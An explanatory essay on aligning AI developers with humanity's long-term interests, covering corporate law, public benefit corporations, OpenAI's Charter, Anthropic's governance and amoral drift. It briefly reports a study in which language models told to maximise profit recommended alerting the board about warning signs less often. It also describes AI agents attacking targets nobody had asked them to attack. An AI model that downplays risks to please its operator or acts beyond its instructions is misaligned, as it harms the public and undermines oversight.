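# Aligning AI developers and other large organisations with humanity's long-term interests

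## What it would mean for an organisation to serve humanity's long-term interests

Organisational alignment is the degree to which what an organisation actually pursues matches a stated interest, here the long-term interests of humanity. The relevant organisations are those that decide how the world builds and uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They include the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the firms that supply chips and data centres, the large investors behind both, and a few governments. The term borrows from AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Success in that field would not guarantee organisational alignment. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly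 and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of everyone else.

A few organisations hold most of the means to build such systems. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

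OpenAI and Anthropic, though, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies rather than owning the chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A reform that applied only to those developers would therefore miss any cloud companies they rent from, and probably more than half of the world's AI computing power.

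### Where an organisation's objective comes from

A company's objective is roughly the direction in which many separate pressures push its decisions. The founders write a purpose into the charter. Shareholders provide money and elect the board, which hires the chief executive and sets their pay. Customers can go elsewhere, staff can strike or leave, and the law forbids some actions. These pressures often conflict, and the written purpose may not be the strongest. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) emphasises pay most. He observes that executives and directors hold share options, so the people whose job is to restrain the company profit from the same rise in share price that the company is pursuing.

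The law steers an organisation's leaders mainly through fiduciary duty, which requires directors or trustees to act for those they serve and not for themselves. The judge Nathan Cook described a simple example in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (2026). MPower Financing, a student-loan company, needed cash urgently in January 2025, and two investment funds offered it. Two of MPower's directors, who owed their seats to one of those funds, stayed out of the vote.

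Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should put the interests of the company's shareholders first. Its best-known defender, the economist Milton Friedman, held that managers must also keep their contracts, obey the law and respect ordinary moral expectations, as the Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong* sets out. Under the rival stakeholder theory, managers should balance shareholders' returns against the interests of employees, customers and the local community, even where that lowers the returns.

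The standard court example of shareholder primacy is the case of craigslist, a classified-advertising site. eBay had paid millions of dollars for a stake in the company and later sued two of its directors, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who wanted the site to serve communities. The Delaware judge admired that aim but held that a for-profit company is "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends" when other shareholders want a return (reprinted in Litigation & Trial, *eBay v. Newmark*, 2010). Scholars disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* concludes that a duty to maximise shareholder value may still leave room for a social aim. Cook describes the duty for ordinary Delaware companies as one to maximise shareholder value over the long term, with other people's interests counting so far as they serve that end. A board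 can therefore spend heavily on AI safety if it believes accidents would hurt its shareholders, but a strict reading of the duty constrains a board that believes shareholders would do better without the spending.

That can easily happen, because much of the harm from a bad decision may fall outside the company. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. A firm that clears a rainforest keeps the revenue, while people who never deal with the firm live with the damage. In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to have directors' fiduciary duty cover such costs. He argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that investors commonly own shares across the whole market, so directors who truly served them would not enrich one firm by damaging the economy. The court rejected this argument. Morris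 James' *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, et al* (2024) summarises the ruling as holding that directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to its shareholders as investors in that particular company.

A company can choose to be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. MPower, for example, is a PBC whose purpose is to help international students attend college or university in the United States. Delaware created the form in 2013, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted it.

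Public benefit corporation status frees directors more than it binds them. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the intended beneficiaries have no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance competing interests, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An informed director with no personal stake in a decision is protected unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

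The MPower case was the first to test these rules. The rescue would lift the two funds' holding from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Owners of more than half the shares asked for a vote and never got one, and some shareholders sued. Cook dismissed the suit. He held that PBC directors selling control of a company need not pursue only the best price, and that the shareholders had not overcome the statutory protection. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that informed and disinterested PBC boards should have wide flexibility. A board can also use that flexibility to favour the share price. PBC status is also not hard to give up, because in 2020 Delaware abolished the supermajority vote that companies had needed to adopt or drop it, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon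 Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

### Companies compared with AI systems

Engineers usually train an AI system towards a measurable target that stands in for what they want. The system may then become very good at meeting the target but bad at doing what they want. For companies, profit is a similar stand-in for human welfare. It is often a decent one, since people tend to pay for what helps them, but it fails when customers misjudge what they are buying or when companies harm third parties. O'Reilly cites Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid Oxycontin as non-addictive, and borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". The original goal can also be replaced in stages. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, then a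 count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) notes that making companies pay for all the damage they cause would narrow the gap between profit and welfare but not close it, because the economy would still not reflect everything people value.

Economists have long called this shared structure the principal–agent problem. One party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), who may have other aims or know things the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces AI misalignment to badly stated objectives, unequal information, and conflict among the people the system is supposed to serve. All three apply to a frontier developer. Its mission statement may be vague, outsiders cannot see most of what it does, and its investors,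 users and neighbours want different things.

An organisation's objectives can also carry over directly to its AI systems. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight language models of the 2025 generation review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document paired an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with a company expert's reassurance. When an added paragraph instructed the models to maximise profitability, while cautioning them against both raising needless alarms and missing real problems, the share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent.

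The cases were deliberately borderline, so a lenient judgement of a risk was not necessarily wrong, and three of the eight models barely changed how often they made one. A follow-up with four models suggests that rewording an organisation's purpose may not be enough to fix it. A "stakeholder aligned" objective raised the rate of lenient judgements by 6.4 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with 8.3 points for a profit objective. A safety-only objective left the rate about the same.

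Organisations differ from AI systems in that they are made up of people. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace rewrote a standard argument that advanced AI will destroy humanity so that it applied to corporations: they pursue goals that are not quite human ones and can do far more than any individual, so they will take control of the future and ruin it. Hardly anyone believes this about corporations. Grace meant to cast doubt on the original argument, but the explanations she considers for why corporations might be different also matter here. The people in a company can restrain it to some extent, and companies may not be clever or coherent enough to do the worst. An engineer who receives a dangerous instruction can object, resign or ring a journalist. She has values of her own, which LaCroix regards as the main difference between human agents and artificial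 ones. But she also values her salary and career, so employees do not always restrain the company.

It may also weaken. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. Wages make up around 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending around 70 per cent of national output. If AI systems did most of the work, a company would have fewer employees who could refuse orders, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This is a forecast, and the paper calls for research to estimate how far the process has gone. But the reassuring half of Grace's comparison depends on organisations needing people, and the AI industry is working to remove that need. The point about states matters in its own right because, as *Governments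 pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, observes, the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company.

### Whose interests, and who speaks for them

Almost nobody opposes humanity's long-term interests, but serving them involves several conflicts. The clearest is between people alive now and people who come later. Suppose a developer holds back a powerful model for a year of extra testing. Patients who might have received a treatment developed with the model are worse off. The people who benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe include many who are not yet born and so cannot buy shares, vote or sue. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much future people count and how likely the catastrophe is, and two conscientious boards could reach different answers.

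Others object to the focus on humanity alone, or on the far future. Supporters of the Earth alignment principle, described in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *AI and sustainability* (2025), would also judge AI by its effects on the climate and living things. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that talk of superintelligence as destiny lowers the priority of democratic government, environmental limits and corporate accountability. On that view, a company could invoke the long term to escape scrutiny now.

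Another question is who may speak for humanity's interests. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, rather than simply whether it is aligned. In his example of predictive policing, the communities that the software affects most have the least power to correct it. Edelman and colleagues want institutions to respond to people's lasting values without imposing any single picture of the good life. That requires someone to distinguish lasting values from cravings and fads, and they concede that methods for doing so are still mostly theoretical.

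A narrower standard, keeping humanity alive and able to change course later, is easier to defend. People who prioritise the present, people who prioritise the future and most environmentalists can all accept it. But it doesn't specify how much risk to tolerate or how much delay to accept, and developers disagree about both.

### The hopeful argument

If organisations could adopt such a standard, they might manage advanced AI together instead of racing. That hope depends on four claims, each of which builds on the one before.

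1. People can give an organisation the long-term interests of humanity as its objective.
2. The organisation will keep that objective when it costs money, market share or power.
3. Organisations that share the objective can agree on joint action, such as slowing development while safety work catches up.
4. The agreement can reach everyone able to build comparable systems, including companies and governments that never shared the objective.

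If, for illustration, each of the four claims had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. Partial success is also worth having, since a developer that does no more than keep its promises may still avoid causing an accident.

Under the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, founders can at least put the objective in writing. It is hard to tell whether a company would keep to that objective if doing so has so far also been profitable. A common purpose is not enough for joint action, because two developers may each believe they are the more careful one and conclude that the world is safer if they stay ahead. A common purpose may also be unnecessary, since rivals with purely selfish aims can still reach an agreement if they fear the same disaster. An agreement among American companies alone could cover much of the world's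 computing power but would still leave out China.

There are four main views on these claims. Founders and backers of mission-led AI companies believe that a developer with the right legal structure can compete at the frontier, keep its purpose and draw its rivals towards better practice. Sceptics expect market pressure to push companies back towards profit, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, and they want binding law. Advocates of wider ownership would spread stakes in AI companies across the public, so that the people who live with the consequences also share the control and the proceeds. Institutional reformers, including Edelman and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues, doubt that aligning AI developers can be enough while markets and states push in the opposite direction, and would also change investors, governments and other institutions.

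## The case for building AI companies around a public mission

Supporters of mission-led AI companies expect somebody to build very powerful AI whatever careful people decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached that view before he and others left OpenAI to start the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he does not think it is fixed. If many organisations can build such systems, a careful engineer who stays away leaves the work to people who may care less.

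That reasoning is weaker when only a handful of organisations can do the work, because each refusal then matters more. It also doesn't yet cover what careful people should do once they have joined an organisation.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI set out an early public mission in its 2018 Charter, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also states that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, but this is a statement of aims and gives no member of the public a right to sue.

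OpenAI's Charter makes two commitments that are in tension. OpenAI holds that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also worries that the last stretch before AGI could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

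The promise is a clever way to discourage racing. A company that will join the leader has less reason to cut corners in order to win, and under the Charter, OpenAI's mission is also fulfilled if its work helps someone else succeed. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. Two companies that each think they are the more careful one could both make this promise and never act on it. Merging the efforts of two leading developers would also put AGI in fewer hands, and OpenAI promises in the same Charter not to concentrate power unduly.

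OpenAI now puts more weight on spreading power. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), leaves out the promise to assist a rival. He expects only that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes too far, because the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But that November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman described commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to wind up its own competing project on the strength of a two-year forecast.

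### Knowledge and speed

Another argument for having careful people at the frontier is that they can learn things there that they could not learn elsewhere. OpenAI reports in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, but current ones can, so researchers can learn from their failures.

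This is a good argument for access to frontier models but a weaker one for owning the company that builds them, because an outside researcher with enough access could do much of the same work. But unless a law requires access, developers decide how much outsiders get, and a developer run by safety-minded people may choose to give more.

Developers can also act sooner than legislators. In June 2026 Amodei described the machinery of policy as slow and rickety, and judged that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. A company can change its own rules much faster. Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, before using that model in research to improve its successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is a small first step towards limiting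 how fast AI systems can build better versions of themselves. If it proves workable, legislators will have a tested rule to copy.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the political scientist's worry about who gets to decide. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. Amodei wants more than self-regulation: he wants federal law to set a minimum standard and would leave states free to go further in most areas. The case for mission-led companies therefore depends partly on how companies act before such laws exist and on who advises legislators about what is feasible.

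### The race to the top

One company's careful conduct would do little if its rivals carried on as before. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", the theory that a safety-minded company can use competition to pull its rivals towards better practice. He says explicitly that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

The mechanism Amodei describes works mainly through hiring. Suppose Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and an engineer with two job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei then asks her to tell the other company why she turned it down. He reports that once a few candidates have given the same reason, the other company "almost without fail" becomes much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody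 needs to coordinate it. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can supervise the industry better if companies publish detailed analyses of risk.

Competition for engineers can spread a practice from one company to its rivals only if good engineers are scarce, enough of them care about the practice, and they can see from outside whether a company follows it. Adopting the practice must also cost a rival less than losing the engineers would. Visible and fairly cheap measures, such as publishing test results, should therefore spread this way much more than hidden or expensive ones. Holding back a finished model for months is among the most expensive measures, so it should spread much less.

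The evidence that hiring can influence rivals is Amodei's account. He is well placed to know what recruits tell him, and Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates. But he also asks recruits to pass the message on, so a rival cannot easily tell how much the practice influenced their choice. Rivals may also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Staff pressure can also push the other way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). They rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. Employees at a frontier developer evidently have great power, and how they use it depends on their beliefs and, presumably, on any equity they hold.

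### Embedded evaluators: a practice that a rival promised to copy

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The idea has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

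Within a day, Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Competition for recruits explains little of this copying, because it happened too quickly for anyone to have turned down a job at OpenAI over embedded evaluators. OpenAI had its own reasons to act. Constantin adds that, by Altman's account, the pace of development had already been a main topic inside the company for weeks. A swarm of AI agents had also recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. After that, OpenAI would have found it awkward to ignore its main competitor's public offer of outside scrutiny.

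Existing employees may have mattered more than job candidates. The think tank IFP notes that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Chief executives who read their letter knew that a good part of their own workforce wanted a slower pace. This is still a kind of labour-market pressure, but staff at several companies shared the concern behind it, and Anthropic may not have been its source. Similarly, Amodei remarked in June that other developers had come round to positions Anthropic had advocated for years, but they may have been reacting to the same increasingly capable models rather than following Anthropic.

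The episode does support a more modest version of the theory. Because a leading company made a specific public commitment, a rival could easily match it and would have been embarrassed to refuse. But Altman's reply was only a promise, and the harder test is whether OpenAI gives its evaluators equal access and equal freedom to publish.

### The legal tools

A mission that depends on the current chief executive could be lost when he leaves. Founders have therefore tried to build the mission into the company's legal structure, which the legal scholar Gad Weiss calls "aligned structuring" in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Weiss is sceptical of this approach, but his account is also useful to supporters because he considers each legal tool separately and works out when it might succeed.

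Founders and investors normally share control of a start-up, with investors gaining board seats as they put in more money. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave much of the control to people with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls alignment stewards. At OpenAI the steward is a nonprofit, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the board. This is meant to give major decisions to people who will not get richer by taking a risk at the public's expense.

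The founders can also limit economic rights, meaning rights to the profits. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the caps going to its nonprofit. OpenAI explained that without a limit it might have an incentive to keep pursuing more value and risk deploying something catastrophic. Weiss doubts that a cap addresses this problem well. A large technology company that invests in an AI developer may care more about getting early access to the models or selling it computing power, and a cap on returns limits neither. A cap may even discourage safety spending, since shareholders who cannot share in large future gains have less reason to give up money now.

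The last tool is legal form. Besides the public benefit corporation, founders can use a limited liability company, which can change or remove its managers' fiduciary duties. Weiss thinks either form adds little, because courts seldom second-guess directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who defend safety spending as good for long-term value.

His main criticism concerns control, and he illustrates it with a small model. A steward controls a start-up that is running out of cash. Its new product would be worth 5 units to society, or 15 with an added safety feature. The investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product at once. A steward who cares only about society will give in and release it without the feature, because society would get 0 if the company closed. This happens even though nobody is corrupt or insincere and the steward has full legal control,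 because the company depends on the investor's money.

The steward looks better if the product would do net harm without the safety feature, with a value of −5. In that case she lets the company close. Society still loses from the investor's threat, because the finished product would have been worth 5, but a board that cared only about profit might well have released the harmful version. So even in Weiss's model, a steward who is weak in bargaining keeps the worst products off the market, provided that she can recognise them.

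Weiss distinguishes the costs of conflict, when decision-makers gain from harming the public, from the costs of incompetence, when they mean well but misjudge the danger. Removing a steward's financial stake addresses only the costs of conflict. Trustees who visit a few times a year may understand the technology less well than the founders they oversee, which is a reason to want safety-minded engineers and managers as well as safety-minded trustees.

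Weiss concludes that aligned structuring is very fragile but "not a defective concept". It is most likely to work where the stewards are unusually competent, where outsiders can understand the technology, and where the company does not depend heavily on any one investor, founder or supplier of computing power. Aligned structuring also makes a start-up less attractive to ordinary investors, so it is an option mainly for famous founders. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round in 2021, when the median for a round of that type was $11 million. Fan and Nguyen, who consider the existing structures full of conflicts, propose a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

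These conditions fit awkwardly with the race to the top. A company influences its rivals most when it leads, and leading takes enormous amounts of capital and computing power. But the more it depends on investors and cloud companies for these, the weaker its stewards' formal powers become in practice.

### Speeding up the field

Many critics would accept that Anthropic is more careful than a typical developer but still think its existence makes the world worse off. Even a careful company at the frontier releases strong models, trains engineers, attracts investment and pushes its competitors to keep up. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) also blames the split between them for something like a race to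 build ever more powerful models.

The history of AI companies makes this objection hard to dismiss. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Some of its staff became concerned about its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, later set up xAI as a benefit corporation, and the OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever left to form Safe Superintelligence, which says it is insulated from short-term commercial pressure. Each founder could argue that others would build the technology anyway, and each new company strengthened that argument slightly by adding another developer.

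Amodei concedes the central point, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds that a company behind the leader can still have some influence. He responds that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. He believes the record vindicates the strategy overall, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also argues that abstaining delays medical and economic benefits and could let authoritarian states develop the technology first.

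His most concrete recent example is Anthropic's decision to put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident forced the decision. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay was a real sacrifice. Whether it slowed the field depends on whether competitors used the six weeks to catch up or felt able to take more time themselves.

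The dispute depends on the size of two opposing effects. Suppose the practices Anthropic spreads cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fifth across the industry. The company would still do more harm than good if it raised that chance by more than a quarter by leaving less time for safety work, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and reasonable estimates differ on whether the net result is good or bad.

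Better evidence would have to cover Anthropic's effect on both speed and safety. Rivals' internal planning documents might show whether they brought forward training runs, releases or purchases of computing power in response to Anthropic's models. Evidence on safety would need to identify practices that rivals adopted because of Anthropic, had not already planned, and kept when they became expensive, and show that those practices prevent accidents. The quick agreement on embedded evaluators is only a start on the safety evidence, given what OpenAI was already discussing. Amodei has a large stake in his favourable verdict, and the journalists' unfavourable one, though informed, can't be checked against what would have happened without Anthropic.

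The companies could supply some of the missing facts. Outsiders cannot currently compare Anthropic's six-week delay with the schedule the company would otherwise have followed. Evaluators with employee-like access and the right to publish could make that comparison for the next delay.

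## The case that companies drift back to profit and need binding law

Sceptics of mission-led companies can grant that the founders are sincere. They worry about what happens later, when the company needs more money, more staff and new owners. The economists Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they argue that it can happen even when many shareholders share the founders' aims.

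Hart and Zingales treat shareholders as ordinary people, some of whom care about more than money and pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car. If someone would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution, she presumably wants a company she part-owns to do the same. Milton Friedman answered that the company should make the money and she should give it away herself. That works for charity, which she can fund directly, but not when the company does harm that she cannot undo. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings could spend her dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines. AI offers an even clearer case, because once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, shareholders cannot use their dividends to reverse the release.

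### Why a shareholder might vote no and still sell

Suppose a harmful policy would add 100 to a company's profit and cost outsiders 150. A shareholder owns 1 per cent of the company and gives outsiders' losses a weight of 0.05, so she minds a loss of 20 to strangers as much as a loss of 1 to herself. If her vote is decisive, she weighs her gain of 1 against 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 for the outsiders' losses, and votes no.

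Now suppose the company is worth 1,000 without the policy and 1,100 with it, which makes her stake worth 10 today. A bidder who cares only about money offers her 10.5 for it and offers every other shareholder the same price per share. He announces that once he has a majority he will adopt the policy and force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, 10.2 for a stake like hers. If she sells and the bid fails, she has 10.5 and can buy her shares back for 10. If she sells and it succeeds, she has 10.5 instead of the 10.2 she would have received by holding out.

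Only her conscience could stop her from selling, but her shares are unlikely to decide the outcome. If the chance that they do is one in a thousand, the weight of her moral objection falls from 7.5 to 0.0075, so she sells. The other shareholders sell for the same reason, and the bidder makes 50 by adopting a policy that most of them would have voted down.

The same method does not work in reverse. An idealist who wanted to clean up a harmful company would have to pay about 1,100 for it and end up with a company worth 1,000. A few very rich people might accept that loss once or twice, but nobody could make a profit this way.

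The argument assumes that ownership is scattered, that the law does not already forbid or price the harm, and that each shareholder feels responsible only for outcomes that her own choice decides. Hart and Zingales admit that a strict follower of Kant, who asked what would happen if everybody sold, would turn the bidder down. They reply that if people reasoned this way, most other free-riding would also have disappeared, and it clearly has not.

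Her vote also depends on how she counts the harm. In their 2017 model, Hart and Zingales scaled a shareholder's sense of responsibility to her holding. With 1 per cent of the shares, she would feel 1 per cent of the moral cost, or 0.075, and would vote for the policy. *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) drops the scaling and also has her give weight to the 99 that her fellow shareholders would gain. Her moral cost is then 0.05 × (150 − 99) = 2.55, and she votes no. In the later model, even a slight concern for others is enough to make her vote no once her holding is small, because her own gain shrinks while the harm stays the same.

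For this reason Hart and Zingales want more shareholder votes on social questions, and have little faith in the political process. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) shows that, in its model, such votes produce the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. Those who want binding law agree that amoral drift is a problem but don't accept shareholder votes as the solution.

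Takeovers of the kind in the example have also become rare. American courts have made it hard to threaten shareholders with a much lower second price. Companies can also use the poison pill, a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive and in effect forces the bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales therefore thought in 2017 that the drift might be weaker than it once was, but they expected it to persist because directors and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximise share value. By 2022 they had found that four of the five largest mutual fund families stated their voting aims in terms of economic or shareholder value. Someone who invests through an index fund may therefore never get the vote that the remedy relies on.

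### How the pressure reaches an AI company

The takeover story doesn't fit a private start-up well, because a start-up has few small shareholders for a bidder to tempt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited shareholders' power but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and technology companies they could not do without. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders.

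A start-up has little choice but to pay its staff partly in shares, because it rarely has enough cash to match the pay of a large technology company and banks are reluctant to lend to it. Shares give staff more reason to favour risk. An employee paid only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious company, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. An employee with shares profits from the success, and if she is a skilled AI engineer, she can find another job quickly after a failure. When OpenAI's staff sold some of their shares in February 2024, the sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

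Microsoft was OpenAI's investor, business partner and supplier of computing power. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Like a takeover bidder, a supplier in that position can make the socially minded choice too expensive, and it can do so without buying more shares. The usual takeover defences, such as poison pills, cannot stop a cloud company from withholding servers or stop engineers from resigning.

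The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft helped to reverse the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman. The chapter describes their motives as a matter of speculation. Employees may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman more than the board. In July 2026, 1,300 AI company employees called for the capacity to slow automated research, and many of them presumably held shares. Shares give staff a motive to favour profit, but other motives can outweigh it.

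The need for capital is harder to avoid, because even a company whose whole staff shared its mission would have to pay for computing power. OpenAI has said that donations and investments with capped returns cannot cover the cost of developing artificial general intelligence. The chapter considers two ways to raise money or pay staff without strengthening the profit motive, and finds problems with both.

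A company could award more shares to employees if it met safety goals. Such awards usually run for about three years, though, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Somebody must also decide whether the company has met the goals, and a board that has drifted toward profit would be a poor judge. Alternatively, the company could borrow at low interest on terms that turn the debt into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute the holdings of the people who had pressed for the change. But this requires investors who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them to finance frontier AI.

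Investors and engineers who think the dangers are exaggerated can also take their money and skills to a less careful company. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

### Who can enforce a company's purpose

A court could in principle hold a drifting company to its charter. But in a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares can ask a court to do so. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

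In a private company worth $80 billion, a 2 per cent stake is worth $1.6 billion. Investors with that much money in the company may well care about the mission, but most would lose money by enforcing it. A suit is much easier to bring if the company is listed, because a handful of committed investors could together hold $2 million in shares. They would still have to overcome the statute's protection for directors.

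In a charity, by contrast, the state attorney general or a fellow director can sue directors for neglecting the charity's purpose, although Delaware gives donors no such right. Hart and Zingales also worried that judges, who already find it hard to second-guess directors when the goal is money, would find it even harder to rule on whether a benefit corporation has been faithful to its mission statement.

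An outsider injured by a PBC can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence. She may win compensation, but the suit does not oblige the company to keep its mission. It also normally comes after the harm, so it is little use if the harm is a catastrophe.

### What directors asked for when they sold their companies

The defence of PBCs depends on directors using their freedom well, since hardly anybody can force them to. The constituency statutes that more than thirty American states passed from the 1980s onwards provide evidence of how directors use such freedom. These laws allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities when deciding whether to sell a company. Labour unions supported them because they feared takeovers would bring layoffs.

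Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined what directors did with this permission. They looked for every sale between 2000 and 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a listed company worth at least $50 million in a state with such a statute. They left out states where companies could opt in or out, and buyers who already held 20 per cent or more of the company. This gave them 110 sales in 17 states. For each sale, they read the acquisition agreement and the documents sent to shareholders.

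Private equity buyers make this a good test because they have strong incentives to raise financial returns, often in ways that harm workers. An earlier study that Bebchuk and colleagues cite found that employment at listed companies fell by 13 per cent relative to comparable firms in the two years after such buyouts. Directors who cared about their workers therefore had good reason to ask for protection for them.

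The directors also had time to ask for it, since the median negotiation lasted almost six months. In 78 per cent of the sales, they got the buyer to improve the terms. Shareholders received a median premium of 25 per cent over the earlier share price. The median company's top executives together received about $8 million in connection with their jobs, on top of what they made from their own shares.

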